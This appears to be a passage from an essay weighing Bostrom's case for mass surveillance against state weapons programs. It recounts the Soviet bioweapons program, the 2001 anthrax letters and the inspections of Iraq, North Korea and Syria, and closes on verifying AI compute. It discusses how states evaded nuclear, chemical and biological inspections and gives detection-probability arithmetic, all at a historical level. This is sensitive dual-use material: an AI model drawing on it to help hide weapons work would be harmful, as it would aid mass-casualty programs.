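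Knowledge is less useful to people who cannot carry out the work. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site tested this by randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models or with the internet alone on harmless tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2 percent of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but these differences could also have been due to chance.

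Few people finished in either group, so the trial could not have detected a modest benefit. Its participants were beginners, and a trained scientist such as Rauf might gain more from an AI model because he could tell which answers were good and carry them out. Developers have also released much more capable models since the trial. It is therefore weak evidence about what a skilled group could do with today's models.

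AI models also don't remove some of the obstacles that stopped al-Qaeda. Rauf needed a dangerous strain that nobody would give him, and Sufaat needed access to another scientist's laboratory. Advice might have helped them look for alternatives, but they would still have depended on suppliers and colleagues who could refuse or report them. A group that could use Mosul's university would face fewer such obstacles, so better advice could help it more.

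## States that run weapons programs themselves

A government rarely faces the obstacles that stopped al-Qaeda's scientists. It can keep its own strain collections, build laboratories and hire thousands of specialists, and its police protect the work.

### Why surveillance does not bind the government that runs it

The argument that national preventive surveillance cannot restrain a state program has three premises:

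1. The officers who watch the population report to the government.
2. The government decides what to prohibit, what to exempt and whom the officers should stop.
3. A government does not normally stop work that it has ordered and still wants.

None of these premises depends on the quality of domestic surveillance. Better surveillance of a state weapons laboratory would only give the government more detail about a program it already runs. Even perfect control at home would leave rival states with the same incentives for a safe first strike. Bostrom thinks their situation would be much less alarming if they trusted each other as Finland and Sweden do, but watching citizens doesn't create that trust. It could even reduce it, because a government that can silence critics and catch foreign spies is harder for its rivals to understand.

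The third premise has exceptions, because officials do not always obey their leaders. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 and toxin weapons in early 1970, but CIA officers kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, which the agency disclosed to Senate investigators in 1975. Close monitoring of government laboratories might have revealed the toxin sooner. Surveillance can therefore help leaders control their subordinates, but it can restrain the leaders themselves only if a court, legislature or other body can see the recordings and act on them.

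The earlier model of remaining risk left out state programs. If S is the yearly rate at which these programs cause a catastrophe, through deliberate use or an accident, the total rate is R + S. In the earlier model, the risk over 50 years was about 5 percent with every country monitored and 99 percent of private attempts stopped. If S were one in 200 per year, a figure chosen only for illustration, that risk would rise to 26 percent. Stopping 99.99 percent of private attempts would lower it only to 22 percent.

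### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and became a party when the treaty took effect in 1975. The convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, and it requires members to destroy existing weapons or convert them to peaceful use. Soviet leaders instead expanded their program. In the early 1970s they created Biopreparat, which outwardly made vaccines and other medical products, while the military ran its own institutes.

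Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's second-in-command, later estimated that the whole program employed about 60,000 people at its peak, compared with Bostrom's five plotters. The program's factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan was meant to produce hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in wartime. Soviet scientists also developed smallpox as a weapon, although their government had proposed the worldwide eradication campaign in 1958 and donated much of the vaccine. Countries stopped vaccinating after eradication, so the number of people vulnerable to the virus grew each year.

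In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records, but two pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, kept tissue samples and notes. In 1992 and 1993, a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson interviewed survivors and relatives and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility, and animals had died farther along the same line.

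In January 1984 the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention. *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, a paper Ford (2020) wrote as a senior State Department official, reports that by about 1990 Moscow was offering a few more details about Sverdlovsk but still had not admitted that the program existed.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 while on a business trip to France. He described a program about ten times as large as Western governments had suspected. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992. His superiors had told him that the Americans had a secret program too, but he found no sign of one when he toured American sites in December 1991. He did not need to be a fanatic to do his work, because until that tour he had believed that he was helping his country keep up with a rival.

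Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed the Soviet program in April 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect. He had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, and in May 1992 he told a newspaper that military work had caused it.

### Whether total surveillance would hide programs better

If the Soviet Union had operated Bostrom's Panopticon, the two pathologists probably could not have hidden their samples. Pasechnik might have revealed his doubts to a colleague within range of a microphone, and his superiors would then have canceled his trip. Russia has since discouraged disclosure by making it a crime to reveal information about the old Soviet program, according to the State Department's annual report on compliance with arms control agreements (2025).

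The Soviet Union had a powerful security service, closed cities and restrictions on foreign travel, but Pasechnik still defected. Surveillance also creates new secrets that can be leaked or stolen. In a Panopticon, officers would have seen footage of dozens of people dying in Sverdlovsk's hospitals, and any of them might have copied it. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists a large collection of files about American surveillance. Foreign intelligence services could also steal the recordings.

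A government could limit this danger by turning off the cameras in its weapons laboratories and letting only trusted officers watch the staff. This would add few new potential leakers and give the government a much better chance of catching the existing kind. Total surveillance would therefore probably make exposure rarer overall, but the Soviet case alone cannot show by how much.

A smaller program also has fewer people who might expose it. About 15 years passed between Biopreparat's creation and Pasechnik's defection. Biopreparat had up to 60,000 employees, so they worked at most 900,000 person-years before a scientist of his rank defected. At that rate, a program with 600 employees would go 1,500 years on average without such a defection. A single case cannot establish a rate, and senior scientists know far more than most other employees. But if advances in biology allow governments to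 do the same work with smaller teams, defectors will become a less reliable safeguard even without better surveillance.

### The anthrax letters of 2001

In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI first focused on Steven Hatfill, a former Army laboratory scientist, who later received a settlement worth about $5.8 million. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had sent the letters alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so the case never went to trial.

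The main scientific evidence was genetic. Investigators found several unusual variants among the bacteria from the letters and looked for four of them in more than 1,000 samples from laboratories. Every sample that contained all four appeared to come from a flask that Ivins was responsible for.

In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The results were consistent with the flask being the source, but the same variants might have arisen independently in another culture. The committee did not judge whether Ivins was guilty. The FBI relied on other evidence too, including laboratory entry records showing that he had worked unusual hours at night shortly before the mailings.

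If the FBI was right that Ivins carried out the anthrax attacks, the government had not authorized them, so they did not come from a state program, and domestic monitoring could have helped. The door system had recorded his late hours, but nobody recognized their significance in time. Ivins even advised investigators on anthrax early in the case. If the FBI was wrong, the attacker may still be unknown.

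The case also shows how a lawful defensive program can add to the threat from private actors. Such a program trains people to handle dangerous organisms and gives them access to samples, so each additional laboratory increases the number of people who could misuse those samples. After the attacks, the United States greatly expanded its biodefense research, and many more people needed such access.

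### Governments that supply or protect a group

A government can exempt a group from surveillance that covers everyone else. The group's members may still wear their tags, but officers have orders to ignore them, so the members count as unmonitored in the model. If governments protected the groups behind 5 percent of attempts and everyone else were monitored, the 50-year risk would be 26 percent, compared with 5 percent under complete coverage.

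Supplying a weapon is riskier for the government than tolerating a group. In a 2013 article in *International Security*, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that a state could not expect to give terrorists a nuclear weapon and remain anonymous. They found that investigators had identified the perpetrators of 97 percent of attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or a major ally. Few states sponsor such groups, so the country attacked could probably work out who had supplied the bomb. A state that supplied a contagious pathogen would also risk infecting its own population. These risks may explain why no state is known to have given a group a nuclear weapon, but they would not deter a government that expected to fall anyway.

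Weapons expertise can reach a terrorist group even if the government never decides to share it. In August 2001 two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Chaudhry Abdul Majeed, met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan and discussed nuclear weapons. Pakistan detained them that October and later released them without trial. After the Soviet collapse, Western governments worried that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills, and from 1994 they funded civilian research for many of them through a center in Moscow. A government that intends to keep its weapons program still has good reason to watch its former weapons scientists.

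### What governments allege today

The State Department assessed in April 2025 that Russia had absorbed the Soviet program and continued to develop it instead of dismantling it. The department pointed to expensive renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad, formerly the Soviet virology center at Zagorsk. Russia has never mentioned work at its military sites in its annual declarations under the convention. The renovations and the secrecy are consistent with a weapons program, but a government might also renovate a secret virology laboratory for defensive research. The department may have stronger evidence that is classified.

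Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) reported that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" program, according to the same assessment, and has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s. The allegation against Iran is more tentative. American officials believe that Iran still intends to do offensive research, but they don't know whether its leaders have ordered scientists to keep that option open. They also struggle to distinguish prohibited work from permitted medical and defensive research. Iran has filed only two declarations since 2011, both incomplete.

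In 2024, China's military continued to research organisms and toxins with possible military uses and used AI in some of this work, according to The Washington Times (2025), which also cited the State Department. The claim that this work could serve a weapons program is weaker than the claim against Russia.

According to the Arms Control Association, the department's April 2022 edition accused Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria of violating their chemical weapons commitments. The finding on Syria concerned the government of Bashar al-Assad, which fell in December 2024. In February 2026 European governments said that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been killed with epibatidine, a toxin found in a South American frog. The Atlantic Council's *Promote the antidote* treats the killing as an example of state-sponsored toxin warfare. Russia denies killing him. Even if the European finding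 is correct, an assassination requires only a tiny amount of toxin, so it does not prove that a state can cause mass casualties.

The accused governments deny having prohibited biological weapons. Russia's foreign ministry called the 2021 edition "information noise" with no conclusive evidence, and accused Washington of hiding its own imperfect compliance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. China says it has never developed such weapons, and North Korea denied having a program in 2017. Iran says it opposes all weapons of mass destruction and often recalls that its people suffered Iraqi chemical attacks in the 1980s.

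Russia makes similar accusations against the United States. In April 2026, Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of its Security Council, claimed that Washington used more than 300 medical laboratories around the world to violate the convention. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) noted that he offered no documented proof. Russia has also alleged since 2022 that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were developing components of biological weapons, which Ukraine denies.

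According to Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*, the departing US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released material in June 2026 about some 40 American laboratories in Ukraine that studied pathogens. The Biological Weapons Convention permits such research for peaceful purposes, so the laboratories' existence does not prove a violation. The UN said in March 2022 that it had no information about a violation, and in November 2022 the Security Council rejected a Russian proposal for an investigation.

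These accusations come from rivals, and the convention has no inspectors who could check them. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* argues that the lack of verification weakens deterrence as well as detection. The case against Russia is the strongest, because Yeltsin confirmed the earlier program and outsiders still have no access to the main military sites. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea monitor their citizens closely, so if any of the allegations against them is true, that monitoring has not prevented the weapons work.

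### Whether stronger states would be more dangerous

One critic of Bostrom's argument points out that states caused the man-made events that came closest to his threshold for devastation, the death of 15 percent of the world's population. By this critic's figures, the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 percent of the world's population, and the Thirty Years' War killed nearly half the people of the Holy Roman Empire. The Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodians, and the communist governments of China and the Soviet Union together probably killed about 100 million people. None of these events reached the threshold, but all of them killed far more people than the deadliest terrorist attack so far, which killed about 3,000 on 11 September 2001.

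The critic infers that surveillance would reduce the smaller danger but add to the greater one. A government has to stay in power to keep a monitoring system running, and it can use the system against people who want to remove it. If many people resent the cameras, the government may be able to deflect their anger by persecuting an unpopular group. It also has reason to seek destructive weapons that nobody else has. A government that can prevent a disaster may still not try to. Many governments, for example, subsidize fossil fuels despite the damage those fuels cause. The critic directs most of this argument against a world government, but much of it applies to national governments too.

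The historical examples support the argument unevenly. Many historians put the losses of the Thirty Years' War well below half the population, and the Holy Roman Empire was a weak state whose emperor could not control its princes or the armies that plundered it. The Mongols conquered much of Eurasia without anything like modern surveillance. Famine caused many of the deaths in China and the Soviet Union, though government policy caused much of the famine. Private groups also lacked the means to kill on such a scale, so their record is weak evidence of what they would do with an easily made pathogen.

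The German occupation of the Netherlands is better evidence that monitoring can increase the harm. The Dutch government had kept detailed population registers for ordinary purposes, and people who trusted it could not know who would use them later. The registers included religion, and the occupiers used them to find Jews. About three quarters of the country's Jews died, compared with about a quarter in France, though historians also cite other causes for the difference, including the more direct German administration and the lack of places to hide.

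Effective states have also prevented many deaths. The criminologist Manuel Eisner estimates that homicide rates in western Europe were more than 20 times higher in the late Middle Ages than in modern times, and stronger states are probably one reason for the decline. Smallpox still killed about two million people a year in 1967, before government vaccination campaigns eradicated it. At that rate, it would have killed more than 90 million people since 1980, close to the toll that the critic attributes to China and the Soviet Union. Bostrom also partly credits treaties and nonproliferation efforts with keeping the number of nuclear-armed states to nine.

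These successes show that a capable state can be worth its dangers, but they came from police forces, courts, vaccination campaigns and treaties, and none required watching everyone all the time. The best reply to the critic is that a state can be strong and still answer to its courts, press and voters. It might not continue to do so after installing the Panopticon, because its leaders could use the system to intimidate judges and track journalists.

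The dispute depends largely on how often private attempts would succeed without monitoring and how often monitoring would lead to additional state catastrophes. Suppose a state catastrophe and a private one would do equal harm, and full monitoring stops 99 percent of private attempts. If one private attempt would otherwise succeed every ten years, monitoring is worthwhile unless it adds state catastrophes almost as often. If one would succeed only every 1,000 years, one additional state catastrophe in that time would cancel the benefit. Bostrom's argument is strongest if weapons become very easy to make, while the critic's is strongest if they remain difficult to make and governments change for the worse fairly often.

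### Military AI programs

Bostrom lists AI and swarms of killer drones among the technologies that might one day give states a reason to strike first. National surveillance would restrain a military AI program no more than a biological one. Police who might stop a private citizen from building a drone swarm would not stop the defense ministry from building one.

The comparison between military AI and biological weapons is poor in other respects. No treaty bans military AI in the way the Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons, so a government can pursue it openly without breaking a treaty commitment. Much of it is also far from a weapon of mass destruction. Armed forces use AI to schedule repairs, translate documents and sort satellite images, and the same software may have civilian users.

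Private companies do much of the development, and their employees can sometimes object publicly. In 2018 thousands of Google workers protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the US military. Google decided not to renew its contract, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies. Unlike Pasechnik, who had to leave his country to reveal what he was working on, the Google workers could criticize their employer without leaving theirs, but they couldn't make the government stop either.

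AI is also more closely connected to domestic surveillance than biological weapons are. An army could adapt some of the Panopticon's software to find targets, so a government that built the system to stop private plots might end up improving its own weapons.

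## How hidden state programs are detected from outside

A government that wants a forbidden weapon will not report itself, so other countries have to find the program. Verification means checking from outside whether a state keeps an arms control commitment, and it depends on that state's consent in a way that surveillance of a population does not. A treaty sets out what each member must declare, where inspectors may go and how much notice they must give. Intelligence agencies can use spies and satellites to look for hidden programs without permission, but they can seldom walk through a factory and take samples.

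### How nuclear safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, runs the most developed detection system. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970, all members except the five recognized nuclear powers promise not to make nuclear weapons and accept "safeguards", the IAEA's checks on all their nuclear material in peaceful use.

A state starts by declaring its material and facilities. It has to give the agency the design of each plant, so that inspectors can decide where to measure and where to put cameras. It then reports what enters, leaves and remains at each site, much as a shop keeps track of stock. The difference between what the books predict and what people measure is the "material unaccounted for":

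material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − measured closing stock

Inspectors compare a plant's records with the state's reports, check seals, review camera recordings, and count or measure a random sample of items. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms (2022) lists ways a state might deceive them, such as falsifying records, replacing real fuel elements with dummies, or borrowing material from another plant during a visit. Random sampling makes such deception risky. If a state has replaced 10 of 200 fuel elements with dummies, testing about 40 gives inspectors a 90 percent chance of finding at least one, while testing four or five gives them about a 20 percent chance. The IAEA used 90 and 20 percent as its "high" and "low" detection probabilities in its 2001 glossary.

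The agency also has to decide how much missing material matters. Its "significant quantity" is the approximate amount that might be enough for a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. A skilled designer might need less. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Energy Department uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which would be expensive for an underfunded agency.

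How quickly inspectors need to notice a loss depends on how long a state would take to turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three months for material in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. In 2001 its goals for detecting a sudden diversion were one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that had not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. A state with plutonium metal and everything else ready could therefore have finished the parts before the next scheduled check.

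Accounting works well for items that people can count, but much less well in a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel to extract plutonium. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its annual balance has a standard error of 1 percent, that error is 80 kilograms. Inspectors who accept a false alarm in 5 percent of years would then have a 90 percent chance of detecting a loss only if it reached about 234 kilograms, or 29 significant quantities. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, concluded that conventional accounting could not reliably detect the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium a year at a plant handling much more than 100 tons of spent fuel. Cameras, seals and more frequent measurements reduce the problem, but according to the study, it is hard to determine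 by how much.

The nine nuclear-armed states face the fewest checks. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. It checked only selected facilities in China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States, and only the items covered by safeguards agreements in India, Israel and Pakistan. North Korea admits no inspectors.

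### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT and accepted safeguards, then ran a secret nuclear weapons program for about a decade without the IAEA detecting it. Inspectors visited the declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad twice a year. Those facilities occupied not much more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). Much of the secret work took place in other buildings there, which inspectors had no routine right to enter.

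Iraq's nuclear weapons program was discovered only because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything it had that could contribute to a nuclear weapon, and told the IAEA to inspect immediately. Iraq first denied having any material usable in weapons. When a team arrived in May, it found bombed buildings that someone had stripped of equipment and then damaged further, with debris from elsewhere scattered over them. Iraq said another site, Tarmiya, had made electrical transformers, but the inspectors noticed that it had needed an enormous supply of electricity.

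Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs they had buried near Tuwaitha. Inspectors followed the discs to a military camp, where guards kept the inspectors out for three days while the equipment disappeared. When the inspectors arrived unannounced at another camp, two of them climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two colleagues chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment. The discs were magnets for separating uranium isotopes electromagnetically, a method the United States had abandoned decades earlier and few outsiders expected anyone to revive.

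On 7 July Iraq admitted to three methods of enriching uranium and to nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. In September, acting on intelligence, inspectors found documents in Baghdad that described work on a bomb. Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a parking lot for several days for refusing to give the papers back.

In *Timeline Iraq*, Baute (2004) blames the whole international community for assuming that NPT members would keep their promises and that inspectors therefore needed only to check what states declared. Baute ran the IAEA's Iraq office and had an interest in defending its work, but the events of the next decade largely support his view that inspectors with enough authority can find a hidden program. By early 1994, inspectors in Iraq had ensured that all weapons-usable material was removed and the related equipment destroyed. But after a senior official,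 Hussein Kamel, defected in August 1995, Iraq handed over many more documents on its centrifuge and weapons work, which suggests that even very intrusive inspections had left some gaps.

The inspectors were also right about Iraq in 2003. They had been absent for nearly four years, and satellite images and defectors' stories were not enough to establish what was happening on the ground in that time. After returning in November 2002, they made 247 nuclear inspections at 147 sites. On 7 March 2003, the IAEA's director told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The American-led invasion began 13 days later, and the search afterward found no such program either.

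Few countries would accept the inspections imposed on Iraq, which had lost a war and was under economic sanctions. The Security Council had given inspectors access to any place, document or person. Iraq's experience shows what very intrusive verification can do, but it is weaker evidence of what a government would allow voluntarily.

### The odds of visiting the right site

Suppose a country has 200 declared sites, one of which is violating a treaty. If inspectors choose 20 at random each year, they have a 10 percent chance of visiting the violating site that year. If it keeps up the violation for ten years, the chance that they visit it at least once is

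1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

or about 65 percent. Doubling the number of inspections would raise this to 89 percent. A visit may also miss a violation. If each visit had only an even chance of noticing it, the chance of detection over ten years would be about 40 percent.

None of this helps if the work is at an undeclared site, because inspectors choose from a list that doesn't include it. Even if they visited all 200 declared sites every year, they would not find it. A government that knows how the system works therefore has good reason to build its weapons plant at a site it hasn't declared.

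The Office of Technology Assessment judged that finding undeclared facilities was probably more important than slightly better checks on declared ones. An example with invented numbers illustrates why. If there were an 80 percent chance that a violator would use an undeclared site, inspecting 20 declared sites a year would give only a 13 percent chance of visiting the right place within ten years. Doubling the inspections would raise that to 18 percent. But if intelligence and other clues had a 5 percent chance each year of leading inspectors to an undeclared site, combining these leads with the original 20 inspections a year would give a 45 percent chance. Declared sites still need inspecting, because a state would otherwise find it easier to divert material from them than to build a secret plant.

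### The Additional Protocol

After Iraq, the IAEA set out to check whether countries' declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement. A country that accepts it must also report on its uranium mines, nuclear research, equipment exports and all the buildings at its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit many more places at short notice and wipe surfaces for particles that may reveal what people did there years earlier. The agency compares the results with trade records, satellite images and information from other governments.

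Baute argues that with this authority, inspectors would have prevented Iraq from hiding most of its work at Tuwaitha. A separate site such as Tarmiya would have been harder to find, because someone would first have had to suspect it. The protocol doesn't let inspectors search a country at will. The older agreements also allow the IAEA to request a "special inspection" of an undeclared place, but if the state refuses, the agency can only report the refusal to the Security Council.

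If the IAEA finds no signs of diversion or undeclared work in a country that has both agreements, it can eventually draw what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use. A violation can be proved, but, as the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out, compliance "can never be established definitively".

### What North Korea's withdrawal showed

Inspectors caught North Korea much sooner than Iraq. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* says its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. Within months, the agency's samples suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, which North Korea called military installations and refused to open. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection, using that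 power for the first time.

North Korea disputed the evidence in a paper for an NPT conference (United Nations, 1995), saying that it had already explained the plutonium traces and that the agency had demanded the inspection before the agency's own experts had redone their calculations. An inspection could have tested that explanation, but North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty, which permits withdrawal on three months' notice. In May the Security Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, "to invite" it to comply, according to a United Nations history of the dispute. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it was due to take effect.

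The argument over access continued, and in May 1994 North Korea began unloading fuel from its reactor (International Peace Institute, 2010). This destroyed much of the physical record of how much plutonium the country had made. A deal with the United States later that year froze the reactor and related plants. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze but never got the access they needed to settle the original question. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General* (2002) says that the agency still could not verify North Korea's 1992 declaration.

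The deal collapsed in late 2002. North Korean officials removed the seals from the frozen plants, turned the surveillance cameras to the wall and ordered the inspectors to leave. The inspectors recovered the tapes from 15 cameras, according to the IAEA. In January 2003 North Korea left the treaty. It claimed that one day's notice was enough because it had already served the rest of the required three months in 1993. It tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

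Unlike Iraq's program, North Korea's was detected, but detection did not stop it. Other governments knew the monitoring cameras had been shut off and still had to decide how to respond. The case also exposed a weakness in the treaty, since a member can build up nuclear material and expertise under safeguards and then leave. Iran's nuclear program has raised similar questions about what should happen when inspectors lose access.

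### Chemical weapons and Syria's missing sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for every member. It had 193 members by November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside. Members declare any chemical weapons and weapons plants, along with factories that handle certain chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched the destruction of every declared stockpile. The United States was the last to finish, in 2023. Inspectors also make routine visits to civilian chemical plants, but they can reach only a small share each year.

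Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member country, including undeclared sites, and that country has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an abusive request only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The inspected state may cover secret equipment and can wait up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country before letting them into the site. That would be long enough to move documents or portable equipment, but probably not to remove every chemical trace from a production plant.

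No member has ever demanded such an inspection. A government that asked for one might reveal how it learned about the site, be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, or provoke the accused state into demanding one in return. The power to demand one may still discourage some violations, but nobody knows how well it would work.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which ships carried abroad for destruction. OPCW experts soon found gaps in the declaration, including traces of unreported chemicals, and spent the next decade asking Syria about them. During that time, OPCW investigators concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin and chlorine again.

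The extent of the gap became clearer after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Syria had declared 26 sites, but information given to the OPCW suggests that more than 100 others may have been involved in its chemical weapons program, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2026). Syria's new government let inspectors visit 23 places, at least two of which it might have to declare. In August 2026 the government destroyed 42 munitions from the old program, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

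Verification in Syria still removed a large stockpile that the government could otherwise have used, and the inspectors' doubts about the rest were justified. But they could not establish the full extent of the program until a government that wanted to help them took power.

### Biological weapons and the failed protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so even the sites its members declare get no routine visits under the treaty. A member that suspects another can request a consultation or complain to the Security Council, where the accused state or its ally may have a veto. The Soviet Union built its large biological weapons program under this arrangement.

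Members tried to add inspections in the 1990s. By 2001, after more than six years of talks, negotiators had a draft protocol that would have required countries to declare their main biodefense programs, high-containment laboratories and vaccine plants. A permanent organization would have visited a random selection of these and investigated suspected violations, including at undeclared sites.

The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheaters, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons and a violator could hide the evidence before a visit. They also feared that inspectors would expose drug companies' trade secrets and weaknesses in American biodefense. At a conference that December, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate. Other members objected, and the conference broke up without agreement.

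The American objection had some force, because a visitor to a vaccine plant may find only things that could serve a lawful purpose, and a clean report could give false reassurance. But supporters of the protocol did not need it to catch every violator. A state that had to disguise a weapons plant as a vaccine plant, keep its records consistent and prepare its staff for visits would have to work more slowly and involve more people who might talk. Nobody knows how much that would have deterred states, since the protocol never took effect. Letting the United States refuse visits to keep its biodefense work secret would also have let other countries refuse them, including any that used biodefense as a cover for a weapons program.

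Limited talks resumed in December 2022, when members created a working group to recommend ways to strengthen the convention. Its subjects include verification, according to a US statement in EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*. The group works by consensus, so any member can block its decisions. In December 2024 it failed to agree on new bodies for scientific advice and technical cooperation, even though neither would have carried out inspections. The next full review of the convention is due by the end of 2027.

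In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how it would work. Software could plausibly compare scientific papers, equipment purchases, satellite images and official declarations to identify laboratories whose activities don't match their stated purpose. It could not reveal what happens inside a laboratory that published nothing and bought ordinary equipment.

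False alarms would also be a problem. Suppose such a system examined 10,000 laboratories, five of which were doing prohibited work. If it flagged 90 percent of the violators and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others, it would produce about 104 alarms, of which only four or five would be correct. That would be a great help to inspectors, who could visit 104 laboratories much more easily than 10,000, but the convention has no inspectors.

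### Why some weapons are easier to verify

Nuclear verification works as well as it does largely because a nuclear bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, and both are hard to produce. The facilities are also often conspicuous. Reactors give off heat, and some enrichment methods use a great deal of power, as at Tarmiya, although a modern centrifuge plant is smaller and easier to hide. Inspectors can also measure the difference between reactor fuel and bomb material. If they find particles enriched to 90 percent at a plant permitted to enrich uranium only to 5 percent, the plant is plainly breaking the rules.

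Chemical weapons are harder to detect in each respect. Many of their ingredients have large civilian markets, and an ordinary chemical plant may be able to make the weapons agents. Still, a stockpile big enough for a war takes up space and leaves traces. Nerve agents such as sarin also have almost no peaceful use, so inspectors who find one in a shell don't have to argue about its purpose.

Inspectors have the least evidence to examine when a weapons program is biological. Weighing the material would tell them little because bacteria multiply. The work can also take place in an ordinary building. A government can say it needs a dangerous strain to test a vaccine, and no instrument can determine whether that is the real purpose.

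Some biological work would be easier to identify. Filling bombs with anthrax or growing it by the tonne is hard to explain as peaceful work, and the large Soviet factories were visible from the air, though outsiders could not tell what they made. Verification might therefore have a fair chance of detecting a program built for a long war, but much less chance of detecting a small team working on a contagious pathogen, which would not need to be produced in large quantities.

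### Whether outsiders could check AI development

AI development looks more promising on the first two points. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make, and their data centers use so much power that they are hard to conceal. The third point is harder because the same chips can run a chatbot, design a drug or train a forbidden model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes computing power as much more "dual-use" than fissile material or even DNA synthesis tools.

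*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes one possible limit, a "compute threshold", which is the amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. It is similar in role to the IAEA's significant quantity. An agreement could limit either the total number of calculations in a training run or the speed at which a group of chips can perform them. Inspectors would then have to verify the use of all computing power above the threshold.

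Much recent work on methods comes from American export controls, which restrict who may buy advanced chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, review methods the United States could introduce within about a year. They rate physical inspection as established and highly effective, because inspectors can check serial numbers against sales records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also considers inspections usable now, but notes they take a lot of labor and cannot monitor a site continuously.

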